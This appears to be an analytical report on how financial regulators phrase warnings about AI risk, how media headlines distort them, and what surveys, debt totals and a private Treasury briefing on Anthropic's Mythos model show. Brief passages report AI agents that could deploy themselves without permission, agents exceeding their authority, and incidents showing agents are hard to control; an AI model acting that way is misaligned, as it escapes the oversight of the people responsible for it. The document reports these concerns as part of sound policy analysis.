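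The biggest change was in Bailey's requests, which became much more practical. The April letter called for monitoring. By August he wanted governments to support the safe release of new models, and he wanted firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once.

### The Bank of England's reports of July and November 2026

The Bank of England's two reports of 2026 are easier to compare because both open with a summary that covers much the same ground.

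| Subject | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of AI agents | Absent from the summary; discussed briefly in the body | In the summary: recent incidents have "further illustrated" the challenges in "aligning and controlling" agents |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | In the body, as "an important medium-term issue" | In the summary, among the notable recent advances |
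| Financing of AI companies | Complex and opaque debt "could increase risks to financial stability" | Complex, circular and opaque financing "is also contributing to a deepening of interconnections" |
| AI companies' future earnings | A reassessment "could trigger a fall in equity prices" | "Repeated swings" in expectations have contributed to volatile markets |
| Effect on other borrowers | Little evidence that AI companies are crowding out others | AI investment "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates" |

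The first row shows that the behaviour of AI agents was given more prominence and went from being evidence of the models' limits in July to evidence of danger by November. In July, the Bank of England cited a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, about the agents that leading AI companies use internally. METR had concluded that these agents could plausibly deploy themselves without permission but could not do so robustly. The Bank used this finding to help explain why the models could not yet carry out reliable, undetected attacks on well-defended targets.

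The November wording on agents is still vague. In the summary, the Bank of England does not identify the incidents, and it uses "aligning", a term from AI research that many bank directors will not know. In the next sentence, the Bank connects AI's progress to cyber and operational risks and to firms' dependence on common technology, but it does not explain how an agent that ignores its instructions would interrupt a payment or empty an account.

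In the rows on financing and earnings, the verbs changed from the conditional to the present tense. The Bank had some grounds for this, because investors changed their minds about AI earnings several times between the two reports. The Bank also became more direct in its use of the word "circular". In July it used the word in quotation marks in the body of the report, in a sentence about what companies' revenue forecasts "may reflect". In November it used the word in the summary without quotation marks, as its own description of how the industry raises money.

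Some sentences hardly changed between the two summaries. In both, the Bank wrote that the UK financial system had been resilient and worried about several weaknesses causing trouble together. A reader looking only for alarming passages could easily miss how much of the November report repeated the earlier one.

### How officials qualify a warning

"May" and "could" are the most common qualifications, and their effect depends on how many of them a sentence contains. Bailey wrote in August that frontier AI "may" make cyberattacks much faster, larger and cheaper, and that this "could undermine market confidence system-wide". Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes the sentence. Because the loss of confidence requires both steps, a reader who takes each word to mean a 20% chance will put its probability at 4%, while one who takes each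 to mean 80% will put it at 64%. The sentence permits both readings, although the resulting estimates differ by a factor of sixteen.

The Bank of England attached more conditions to its warning about trading agents in July. It said that if AI systems improve at financial decisions and start to outperform older models in tests, firms may rely on them more, in ways that increase the risk of many firms trading alike. The Bank called such dangers "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative" than cyber risk. It also reported that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. That detail is more useful to readers than another "may" because it shows how far current use is from the feared outcome.

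A qualification is also more informative when it comes with the reasons for the uncertainty. The Bank wrote in July that the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how much further the models improved, how quickly criminals got hold of them and how quickly firms sped up their repairs. Readers can follow all three in the news and revise their opinion before the next report, which they couldn't do with an unexplained "may".

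Officials have been much blunter about what the models can do. In a joint statement in May 2026, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA wrote that frontier models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. In the next sentence, as quoted by Insurance Journal, they made the danger conditional, writing that these capabilities amplify the threat to firms and to financial stability "if used maliciously".

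It is reasonable to state the capability as fact and the harm as a possibility, because the evidence for the two is different. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one difficult task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. But the institute's cyber tests did not include active defenders, as the Bank pointed out in July. The May statement would have been more accurate if it had mentioned this limitation, which was relevant to its readers because they were responsible for defending against attacks.

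Another technique is to pair a benefit with a risk. The Bank wrote in July that frontier AI would help improve cyber defence but also make attacks more sophisticated and damaging. The November summary describes AI investment as supporting global growth, then discusses how companies finance it. Such pairs are fair if both statements are true, but they do not show whether the benefit or the risk is larger.

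The Bank similarly pairs reassurance with warnings about vulnerability. In July, it judged that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, then wrote "Nevertheless" and listed things that might amplify the fall. In the decision rule, the reassurance lowers q, the chance that the warning sets off a crisis, because depositors learn that their banks can withstand the shock. It may also lower e, the share of the loss that preparation prevents, if firms read the reassurance but not the list that follows.

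Officials can avoid forecasting by recommending steps that make sense for firms whatever happens. In July, the Bank described three possible futures for AI-assisted hacking, from defenders staying ahead to a system-wide attack, without assigning them probabilities. It wrote that the financial system would have to patch software substantially faster "in any scenario".

The May statement takes the same approach for most of its length. The authorities wrote that firms "should be able to respond to and recover from disruption quickly" (FCA, 2026), but only that they "should consider" defences that use AI. A supervised firm might have to explain to an inspector why it cannot recover quickly, but it can consider AI defences and decide against them.

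### Optimism and warning in one lecture

Bailey gave both messages in a lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November 2026. AI was only part of the lecture, whose title was about central bank independence. He said that investment in AI helped explain why the British economy had held up better than expected, citing business services as an example. He also warned that investors might be paying for gains that would arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), and said that frontier AI had increased the risk of cyberattacks.

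That article's headline mentioned the economic benefit before the valuations. Twenty-eight minutes later, EconoTimes published another article on the same lecture, by a different reporter, under a headline that AI investment "poses risks to financial stability". The next day, the headline of Investment Week's *BoE’s Bailey* (2026) was that AI investment was already helping the UK economy. None of these headlines is false, but a trader who saw only one could have thought Bailey was either optimistic or alarmed, depending on which one it was.

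The two messages are closely connected, because if AI investment is supporting the economy, a sudden stop in it would do more harm than the fall in share prices alone. But Bailey gave no estimate of how much AI investment had contributed, so listeners could not work out how much the economy could lose.

Bailey had sounded less cautious a few weeks earlier. At the end of September he described the risks of frontier AI as real and increasingly significant, without the word "potential" that he had used in his August letter (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) takes its headline from his remark about the AI boom. The remark is easy to understand and unlikely to start a panic, but it is true of every boom and gives an investor no reason to do anything differently.

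### How other authorities put it

The ESRB forecast that attackers would gain more from AI than defenders at first, while the Bank of England listed the factors that would decide which side gained more. The ESRB's forecast is more useful to a bank planning next year's budget. It is also easier to check, because it will be clearly wrong if defenders do well in 2027.

The ECB supervises the banks it was writing to, so it had less need to persuade them. The important part of its July letter was the deadline. The IMF has no such authority over banks and has to rely on argument. In the title of a May 2026 article, it wrote in the present tense that financial stability risks "mount" as AI "fuels" cyberattacks. The Bank of England cites the article for the narrower point that trouble at a single shared supplier or in a single piece of shared software can spread to many firms.

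Some regulators write about AI mainly as a matter of good management. FINRA, the private body that oversees U.S. brokerage firms, raised concerns in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that their reasoning might be hard to trace afterwards. FINRA offered suggestions but made no new rules. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) includes AI in its guideline on the risks of relying on models, which it published in September 2025 and which takes effect in May 2027.

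FINRA and OSFI wrote for compliance staff, and a trader would find little to act on in either text. Their calm tone is therefore weak evidence that American or Canadian officials worry less about AI than European officials do. It would be better to compare the ESRB's warning with an American document that covers the whole financial system, such as FSOC's annual report.

### When "super intelligence" means AI

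Such comparisons became harder on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It leaves legal definitions unchanged, so laws that apply to artificial intelligence still cover the same systems. A chatbot that answers mortgage questions could therefore be "super intelligence" in an agency's press release and "artificial intelligence" in the law that applies to it.

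The order matters most for the Treasury and, through its secretary, for FSOC. The Federal Reserve is more independent. Governor Michael Barr introduced his speech of 16 November, seven weeks after the order, as one about AI, but a single speech does not show what the Federal Reserve will do in its reports. FINRA is a private body, so an instruction to government agencies does not apply to it directly. Foreign authorities will keep their own vocabulary.

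Researchers often measure official concern by counting words. If FSOC adopts "super intelligence" as its new term, a count of "artificial intelligence" in its annual reports will fall sharply even if the council has become more worried. Researchers also can't treat "super intelligence" in American texts as equivalent to "frontier AI" in British ones, because the Bank of England uses "frontier AI" only for the most capable general-purpose models, while the American term would include a bank's ten-year-old fraud filter.

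Readers may also take the term literally. In AI research and ordinary speech, superintelligence means a machine that far surpasses people at almost everything. Someone who reads that a regulator is worried about "super intelligence" at banks might conclude that such machines already approve loans, and panic. Others might assume the warning concerns a distant future and put off patching their software. Investors might take the word as official confirmation that AI companies have built what they promised, which would push up the share prices that other regulators call stretched. An agency could prevent much of this by explaining in its first paragraph which systems it means.

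### From a letter to a headline

A warning can also lose its qualifications after the authority issues it. The sentence about cyber risk in Bailey's August letter is a useful example because many outlets reported it on the same day. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* quotes the sentence from the letter, where it begins "For the financial system". The FSB left those words out of its press release, then summarised the sentence in a one-line teaser on its website, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Reuters reported the letter, and The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* followed Reuters. Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* gives another version.

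| Text | Wording | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter, quoted by Wealth Professional | "the most immediate concern is the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk" | |
| Press release, Financial Stability Board | The same, without "For the financial system" | Reads as a ranking of frontier AI's dangers |
| Teaser, Financial Stability Board | The potential impact is "the most immediate concern to the financial system" | Reads as a ranking of all dangers to finance |
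| Reuters report, Seers | "the impact of AI on cyber risk" was the most immediate concern | "Potential" and "frontier" are gone |
| Headline, The Next Web | "AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk" | A possible effect on risk has become attacks, and "immediate" has become "top" |
| Opening sentence, Investment Executive | AI models are "the most urgent threat to the global financial system" | The models themselves are now the threat |
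| Headline, Central Banking | "AI could crash global financial system" | "Could" is back, with a much worse outcome |

The letter's opening is more ambiguous than the press release suggests. "For the financial system" might mean that cyberattacks are the most immediate of frontier AI's risks to finance, or that they are the most immediate threat to finance from any source. The Bank of England's July report supports the narrower reading. The Bank, where Bailey chairs the FPC, called cyber risk "the most immediate concern from rapidly advancing frontier AI", which ranks it only against AI's other dangers. But the FSB's own teaser encouraged the broader reading, so journalists are not solely to blame for it.

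"Immediate" also describes how soon a danger could arrive, whereas "top" describes its size. A small danger that could arrive next week is more immediate than a large one that might arrive next year. Bailey may well have considered fragile government bond markets the larger danger, but a reader of The Next Web's headline would have concluded the opposite.

The qualifications often appeared further down the page. Investment Executive quoted the letter's "may" a few lines below its opening, and Infosecurity Magazine opened by describing the global financial system as "at risk" but later quoted the full conditional sentence. People who read to the end were reasonably well informed, but the qualifications did not reach those who saw only a headline on a phone, or any trading programs that buy or sell on headlines.

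Headlines can also change who appears to be giving the warning. The National's headline on Fitzgerald's article credited it to the "Bank of England chief". Bailey holds that job, but he wrote the letter as chair of the FSB. The Bank has powers that the FSB lacks, so a reader who thought the warning came from the Bank had more reason to expect new rules.

Publications for specialists did better. Roland, writing for a news service that covers regulation, kept both the word "potential" and the explanation of how AI might do harm. The headline of ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) contained no ranking and stated what Bailey wanted bankers to do, which mattered most to readers who have to act on such letters. The article misstated Bailey's first name as George.

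Reports on the Bank of England's July document split in much the same way. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, wrote that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. This wording is very close to the Bank's own, and Bailey used the same three nouns in his August letter. Taaffe-Maguire (2026), writing for a general audience in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, said that the FPC had "questioned the basis" for AI's expected economic benefits. The committee had written that AI could raise productivity and had already helped growth in some regions, but that the size and timing of further gains were uncertain.

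### Testing the wording

Readers can judge a warning's wording partly by whether it states the channel of harm, the steps by which AI would damage the financial system. When the channel is clear, a bank can check whether it applies to its own systems. The August letter does fairly well on cyber risk, since Bailey connected AI-assisted attacks to a small number of shared suppliers and then to a loss of confidence. The November passage on "aligning and controlling" agents does worse because it omits the middle steps.

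Warnings are usually weakest on timing. "Most immediate" ranks dangers without dating them. The cybersecurity agencies of Britain and its Five Eyes intelligence partners were more specific in June 2026, when they warned that AI's cyber capabilities were developing over months, not years. In July, the Bank of England cited evidence that open-weight models might lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. A bank could use that figure to estimate how long it had before criminals could run a similar model without a company's safeguards. Nobody can date a fall in share prices in the same way, and authorities should say so when they warn of one.

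A warning should also include practical advice for its addressees. The May statement and the ECB's letter both do, but the December 2025 sentence about "materially stretched" valuations does not. Such advice is harder to give about share prices, but in July the Bank of England asked market participants to make sure they understood the size and concentration of their exposures, and how these were connected. Investors can do this without selling any shares, and may find that they should borrow less.

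Finally, an author can check whether a sentence would still be true if an editor shortened it. Cutting "potential" from "The potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk" changes the claim, and editors cut adjectives first. A sentence such as "Banks should check this year that they can rebuild their payment systems if a shared supplier fails" is harder to distort because it includes a channel, a date and an instruction. If an editor cuts it to "Banks should check that they can rebuild their payment systems", it is still good advice.

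## Putting numbers on the risk: surveys, debt totals and scenarios

Editors are less likely to change numbers than adjectives, but readers can easily misunderstand what a number counts. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) published results from a survey of people who work in financial markets and estimates of the debt financing AI data centres, among other figures, in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. Three days later, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, described scenarios for AI's effect on the economy.

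### A survey of 23 people

Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask market contacts twice a year about risks to US financial stability. In the autumn survey, 87% of respondents mentioned AI, up from 50% in the spring. The next most cited risk in the autumn was a fall in the prices of risky assets, at 52%. The spring survey, in March and April, covered 20 contacts, including professionals at broker-dealers, banks and investment funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *5. Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. The autumn survey, in September and October, covered 23, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

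The 87% is therefore 20 people. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *聯儲局調查*, gives more results, all consistent with a group of 23. Twelve contacts named a fall in risky assets (52%), eleven named higher long-term interest rates (48%), and ten each named cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt (43%). Each person accounts for a little over four percentage points, so one more mention of interest rates would have tied them with risky assets for second place.

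If the 23 were a random sample of market professionals, the 95% confidence interval for the share naming AI would run from about 68% to 95%. The same calculation for the spring, when 10 out of 20 named AI, gives about 30% to 70%. If opinion had not changed, two random samples of these sizes would differ this much only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. But the New York Fed chooses whom to ask, and its contacts work at similar firms and read the same news, so the true uncertainty is larger than these calculations show, by an unknown amount.

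Concern about AI has grown over four surveys in a row, which is better evidence than the latest jump alone. The share naming AI had already risen from 9% to 30% between the two surveys of 2025, according to LongPort. Other worries have come and gone more quickly. The share naming long-term interest rates rose from 9% to 43% in six months of 2025, as Roland (2025) reports in *US Fed survey finds surge in market practitioners' concerns over AI*. In spring 2026, three-quarters of contacts named geopolitical risk and 70% named oil and gas prices, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). By autumn both ranked below AI, so neither can have been above 52%.

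These figures count how many contacts named each shock as among the most relevant over the next 12 to 18 months. The 87% for AI would be the same whether the 20 people who named it each saw a 5% or a 60% chance of serious trouble. The number of mentions also depends on how broad a category is. Contacts who named AI talked about high share prices, AI-assisted cyberattacks and complex financing, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for a Chinese financial news service. Some of these worries overlap with other categories, and at least nine of the 23 contacts must have named both AI (20 mentions) and a fall in risky assets (12 mentions).

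The most frequently mentioned risk may not be the worst one. 樊 reports that cyberattacks and government debt had potentially the most severe consequences, although fewer than half of the contacts named either.

The survey answers may also partly reflect the authorities' own warnings, as Morris and colleagues cautioned. The contacts replied in the weeks after Bailey's August letter, which many of them had probably read about.

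### From 20 contacts to "the Fed says"

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed said the survey does not represent the views of its Board or of the New York Fed. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) attributes the 87% figure to "contacts surveyed" rather than to the Fed.

Many headlines presented the risk that most people mentioned as the biggest risk. CNBC's was "AI risks are the biggest threat to the financial system, Fed survey finds". *What the Fed's AI risk survey means for investors* (Owen, 2026) quotes that headline and points out that the figure measures neither likelihood nor size. The next day, International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) extended the result to the whole world, although the New York Fed had asked about the United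 States.

Two headlines in other languages went further. The Chinese headline of 汇通财经's *美联储最新调查预警* (2026) stated that more than 80% of respondents were most worried about AI. The 87% figure cannot support that claim, because it includes contacts who thought of AI last as well as those who thought of it first. The Thai headline of RYT9's *เฟดชี้ AI เป็นความเสี่ยงอันดับ 1* (2026) left out the contacts and attributed to the Fed the view that AI is the number one risk.

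This mistake is worse than dropping a "may" or a "potential", because it attributes the view to the wrong source. A trader might reasonably pay little attention to the opinions of 20 anonymous people in the same business, but will take a central bank's ranking of threats much more seriously, partly because other traders will. In its own, calmer assessment, the Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and warned that fast-growing debt and complex financing could create vulnerabilities.

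### What the debt totals count

The Fed's report also had a section on borrowing for data centres, unlike the previous five editions. The section contains several large figures that are easy to confuse with each other and with the Bank of England's estimate.

| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Over $680 billion | New debt for "advanced computing", the Fed's term, issued in 2026 up to October |
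| Over $1.1 trillion | All public debt for advanced computing still outstanding in October |
| About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| Over $3 trillion | Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees that the same seven companies do not record as debt |
| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banking groups' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related funds and vehicles |
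| Over $305 billion | Bonds issued by the largest technology companies in 2026, as estimated by the Bank of England |

The Fed's $680 billion is more than twice the Bank of England's $305 billion, mainly because the definitions differ. The Bank counted one kind of debt from one group of companies. The Fed counted debt by its purpose, and its borrowers include developers who build data centres and rent them to technology companies. Riskier borrowers cannot explain the whole gap. 樊 reports that investment-grade technology companies, which have strong credit ratings, issued most of the Fed's total, or over $340 billion, which is already more than the Bank's figure. The rest of the gap could come from companies just outside the Bank's group, borrowing other than bonds, or different cut-off dates.

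Neither total necessarily contains the other. If Microsoft sold a bond to buy back shares, the bond would belong in a count of technology companies' bonds but not in a count of data-centre debt. EconoTimes mentions another estimate, $599 billion for 2026, which uses a different definition. A reader who compared these figures by date might conclude that AI debt was growing rapidly or shrinking when only the definition had changed.

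Comparisons within a single definition are more reliable. By the Fed's measure, issuance in the first ten months of 2026 was about five times the $130 billion issued in 2023. Advanced computing grew from less than 6% of new investment-grade debt outside the financial sector in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. A pension fund that buys a broad selection of this new debt now puts nearly a third of its purchases into AI infrastructure, whether or not it set out to invest in AI.

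All the debt totals miss some private lending. The Fed said large private credit deals make the full amount hard to measure, so the $1.1 trillion figure is probably too low.

### Promises outside the balance sheet

Technology companies also make commitments that require no payment today. A company may sign a lease for an unfinished data centre, and the lease becomes a liability on its balance sheet only when it begins. It may sign a take-or-pay contract, agreeing to pay for electricity or computing whether or not it uses them. A chip maker may guarantee the future resale value of its chips so that a smaller company can borrow to buy them. The Fed counted over $1 trillion in leases that had not started and over $2 trillion in contracts and guarantees.

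The Fed warned that these amounts are "not directly comparable" with debt. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 6% those payments are worth about $9.7 billion today. The company also gets the use of a data centre in return.

A guarantee can be even less like a debt. If a chip maker guarantees that a batch of chips will be worth at least $4 billion in three years, and they turn out to be worth $3 billion, it pays $1 billion. If they are worth $4 billion or more, it pays nothing. Fed Governor Michael Barr described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value", and the seven companies will almost certainly lose much less.

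Still, the companies' recorded debt understates the danger. If demand for AI falls, chips lose value and data centres stand empty at the same time, so many of the commitments come due together while the companies' earnings are falling. These commitments have also grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The Fed also saw an advantage in the arrangement, 信報 reports, because large companies that absorb the losses of smaller ones could limit the damage to the rest of the financial system. Whether they could do so in a deep slump depends on cash flows, which the $3 trillion figure does not measure.

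Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt that these promises support. Barr argued that the lack of transparency could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

*Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads* (Mark, 2026) added Barr's $800 billion of debt to his $3 trillion of other commitments, although Barr had given them separately. The total treats commitments that may never have to be paid in full as if they were debt. 信報 made the opposite mistake and counted the debt as part of the $3 trillion.

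Adding the $3 trillion to the $680 billion would be worse, because it would count some data centres twice. A developer might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre that a technology company has agreed to lease for $15 billion. The lease payments would repay the loan, yet adding the two would give $25 billion of obligations.

### What a scenario commits its author to

*Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) describes three scenarios that Warsh outlined in his speech in San Francisco on 16 November. In the first, a boom, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy grows faster than its long-run average with nearly full employment. In the second, growth also exceeds its long-run average, but AI displaces workers and unemployment rises. In the third, a slump, AI disappoints after heavy investment and stock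 market gains. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises, and the economy later recovers without the productivity gains.

Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and added that the most accurate outcome was probably one he had not described (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He was claiming only that each sequence of events is plausible, so he will not have been wrong if no slump comes.

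An author is still responsible for what a scenario leaves out. Warsh did not discuss inflation, even though many of his colleagues blamed the construction of data centres for rising prices, as Rugaber (2026) notes in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. The omission matters most in the slump scenario, because the Fed can cut interest rates much more easily when inflation is low. Warsh said staff were thinking about attacks on critical infrastructure, but none of the three scenarios includes one. Pringle's full headline ends with "bad actors attacking critical infrastructure", which might lead readers to think the Fed had modelled such an attack.

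A scenario commits its author to much more if it includes a policy response. A March 2026 speech published by the Philadelphia Fed laid out three scenarios for productivity growth and discussed what each would mean for interest rates. The economics blog Money and Banking describes a proposal by Bordo, Levin and Levy for the Fed's rate-setting committee to publish illustrative policy responses to a set of scenarios. Investors would learn more about how the Fed thinks. But if the Fed published a large rate cut as its response to an AI slump, investors might treat it as a promise and borrow more, which would make the slump worse. Warsh avoided this problem by saying nothing about rates, so his listeners could not tell how much of the damage the Fed would try to prevent.

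Scenarios limit alarm because a speaker who describes a crash can also describe the recovery from it, as well as a boom. Their main weakness is that they come without probabilities, so a listener who hears three scenarios may assume that each has a one in three chance. That listener would be far too worried if Fed staff privately put the chance of a slump at 5%, and not worried enough if they put it at 60%.

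Reporters also choose which scenario to emphasise. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) put the job losses in its headline. Rugaber wrote of a "steep drop in the stock market", although Warsh said only that valuations "could fall" in the quoted sentence.

Scenarios would be more useful if they included ways to tell which one was coming true. In another post, Money and Banking asks what evidence would distinguish three possible paths for AI and the economy, and how soon that evidence could appear. Early signs of Warsh's slump might include falling rents for data centres and falling prices for second-hand chips. A list of such signs would let investors revise their opinions gradually instead of waiting for the next speech.

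### Stress tests and cyber exercises

Warsh's slump scenario covers only share prices and unemployment, while a stress test also calculates the losses at each bank. The Fed's annual stress test evaluates large banks' exposures, including those to AI companies, according to EconoTimes. Testing those banks against an AI slump is different, because the Fed would have to decide how far chip prices fall, which tenants abandon their leases, and how losses at private credit funds reach the banks that lend to them.

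Those assumptions would largely determine the result. On exposures of close to $1 trillion, the banks would lose about $20 billion at a loss rate of 2% and about $100 billion at 10%. The total exposure does not show which rate is more realistic, and it combines AI developers with utilities that have millions of other customers.

Banks can learn from a cyber exercise even if nobody knows how likely the attack is. In 2024, the ECB tested 109 banks with a scenario in which an attack had already got through their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to show how they would respond and recover. A similar exercise for frontier AI could assume that attackers hit many banks in the same week through shared software, and that urgent patches keep arriving while staff are still restoring systems. If all the banks pass, though, the public may conclude that they are safe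 from any attack, when they have shown only that they could recover from the one in the test.

### Which number to publish

| Form | What it can show | How people misread it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Which dangers market professionals have in mind, and how that changes | As a probability, or as the central bank's own ranking |
| Debt total | How much money is tied up in AI, and who owes it | As the likely loss |
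| Scenario | How one problem could lead to another | As a forecast |

In the decision rule for warnings, p is the probability of a crisis and L is the size of the loss. Surveys, debt totals and scenarios don't provide p, but debt totals and scenarios help estimate L because together they suggest who would be hurt and how badly.

A survey has more to do with q, the chance that a warning sets off the crisis. If 20 of 23 professionals already have AI in mind, another general warning will surprise few of them. But publishing the survey can still raise q. An investor who has borrowed heavily may have worried for months without selling. From the survey, she learns that almost everyone else is worried too, so she may need to sell before they do.

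Debt totals are the easiest of the three to justify, because the Fed can see more of the borrowing than any single investor. The survey mostly reports market professionals' views to other market professionals.

The Fed could also make its survey harder to misread by printing "20 of 23 contacts mentioned AI" instead of "87%". Headline writers might still call AI the biggest threat, but readers would see how few people the Fed had asked.

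## Choosing between a private briefing and a public warning

When the Fed publishes a survey or a debt total, everyone can read it at the same time. Officials can also warn a few people privately, as the US Treasury and the Fed did in April 2026 when they called in the heads of the country's largest banks to discuss a new AI model. The meeting was in the news two days later.

### The meeting of 7 April 2026

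Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April. The company said the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. It therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to a few dozen organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software first. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank it named among them.

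Anthropic had briefed senior people in government before the announcement, so it did not surprise officials. A week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies about responding to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC.

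On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, called the bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. Many were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest lenders. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names five who came: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank was already part of Project Glasswing.

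Bessent and Powell told the banks to take Anthropic's Mythos model seriously and to run it against their own systems to find weaknesses. The two officials did not raise any specific threat to the banks, according to unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Bloomberg broke the story on Thursday 9 April, and Reuters found two sources of its own the same day. The Fed declined to comment and the Treasury did not respond to reporters. The first official account came on Friday from Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, who confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Bessent had gone "through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

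Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own response to what it found in testing. A viewer could have concluded that the government controlled the release.

The Fed acknowledged the meeting later in the month. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, called such discussions "extremely beneficial" in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), her remarks at an FSOC event on 27 April. The Fed published the text on 1 May, after its interest-rate meeting.

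### What privacy bought

In a private briefing, an official can name a software supplier that worries her, and a chief executive can admit that his bank's systems are old, which neither would do in public. According to the leaked accounts, nobody at the Treasury was very candid, since the officials spoke in general terms. But the sources may have kept the more sensitive parts from reporters, so the conversation could have been franker than the accounts suggest.

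Privacy can also give people time to repair software before attackers learn about its flaws. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws and that software makers had repaired less than 1% of them. Publishing the list of flaws would have been reckless. But advice to run the model and patch faster doesn't reveal them, and Anthropic described the model's abilities publicly on the same day. Anthropic gave software makers most of the time for repairs by restricting access to the model, and keeping the Treasury briefing private probably added little.

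The private briefing's advantages were speed and attention. Bessent and Powell could gather the bank chiefs within hours, whereas the British authorities published their joint statement 38 days after the model's announcement. Chief executives are also unlikely to leave a matter to the IT department when two of the country's most senior officials have summoned them in person to discuss it.

By the following Monday, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos. Solomon told analysts that day that Goldman was "supplementing" its defences, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this was due to the meeting, because a large bank that had read Anthropic's announcement would have wanted the model anyway.

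### What privacy cost

Bessent and Powell spoke to the heads of a handful of the more than 4,000 banks in the United States. ICBA (2026), the trade body for community banks, reported on 15 April that it had approached members of Project Glasswing, the Treasury and the White House to raise small banks' concerns. It had also set up a task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. In June, ICBA was still hoping for "equitable access" to the federal government's AI security resources. Bowman acknowledged that banks "of all sizes" were concerned about getting access to the model.

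The officials had advised the large banks to run Mythos, which only some banks could get, and to take the threat seriously and repair their software faster. Any bank could follow the second piece of advice, so the Treasury could have sent it to every bank in the country the same afternoon.

The warning could also have gone to the banks' suppliers. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that outside vendors were responsible for 30% of data breaches across all industries in 2025. Many small banks rent their main systems from the same few suppliers, so warning one supplier might protect hundreds of banks.

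For two days, only the people at the meeting, including the bank chiefs, knew how worried Powell was. That knowledge might have been worth money to anyone trading shares in banks or security companies.

The lack of a written record created a different problem for the banks. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that the meeting could expose them to lawsuits. If a bank suffered a serious cyberattack, shareholders might say its board had ignored a red flag or its public filings had left out a material risk. Without a record, neither side could prove what Bessent and Powell had said.

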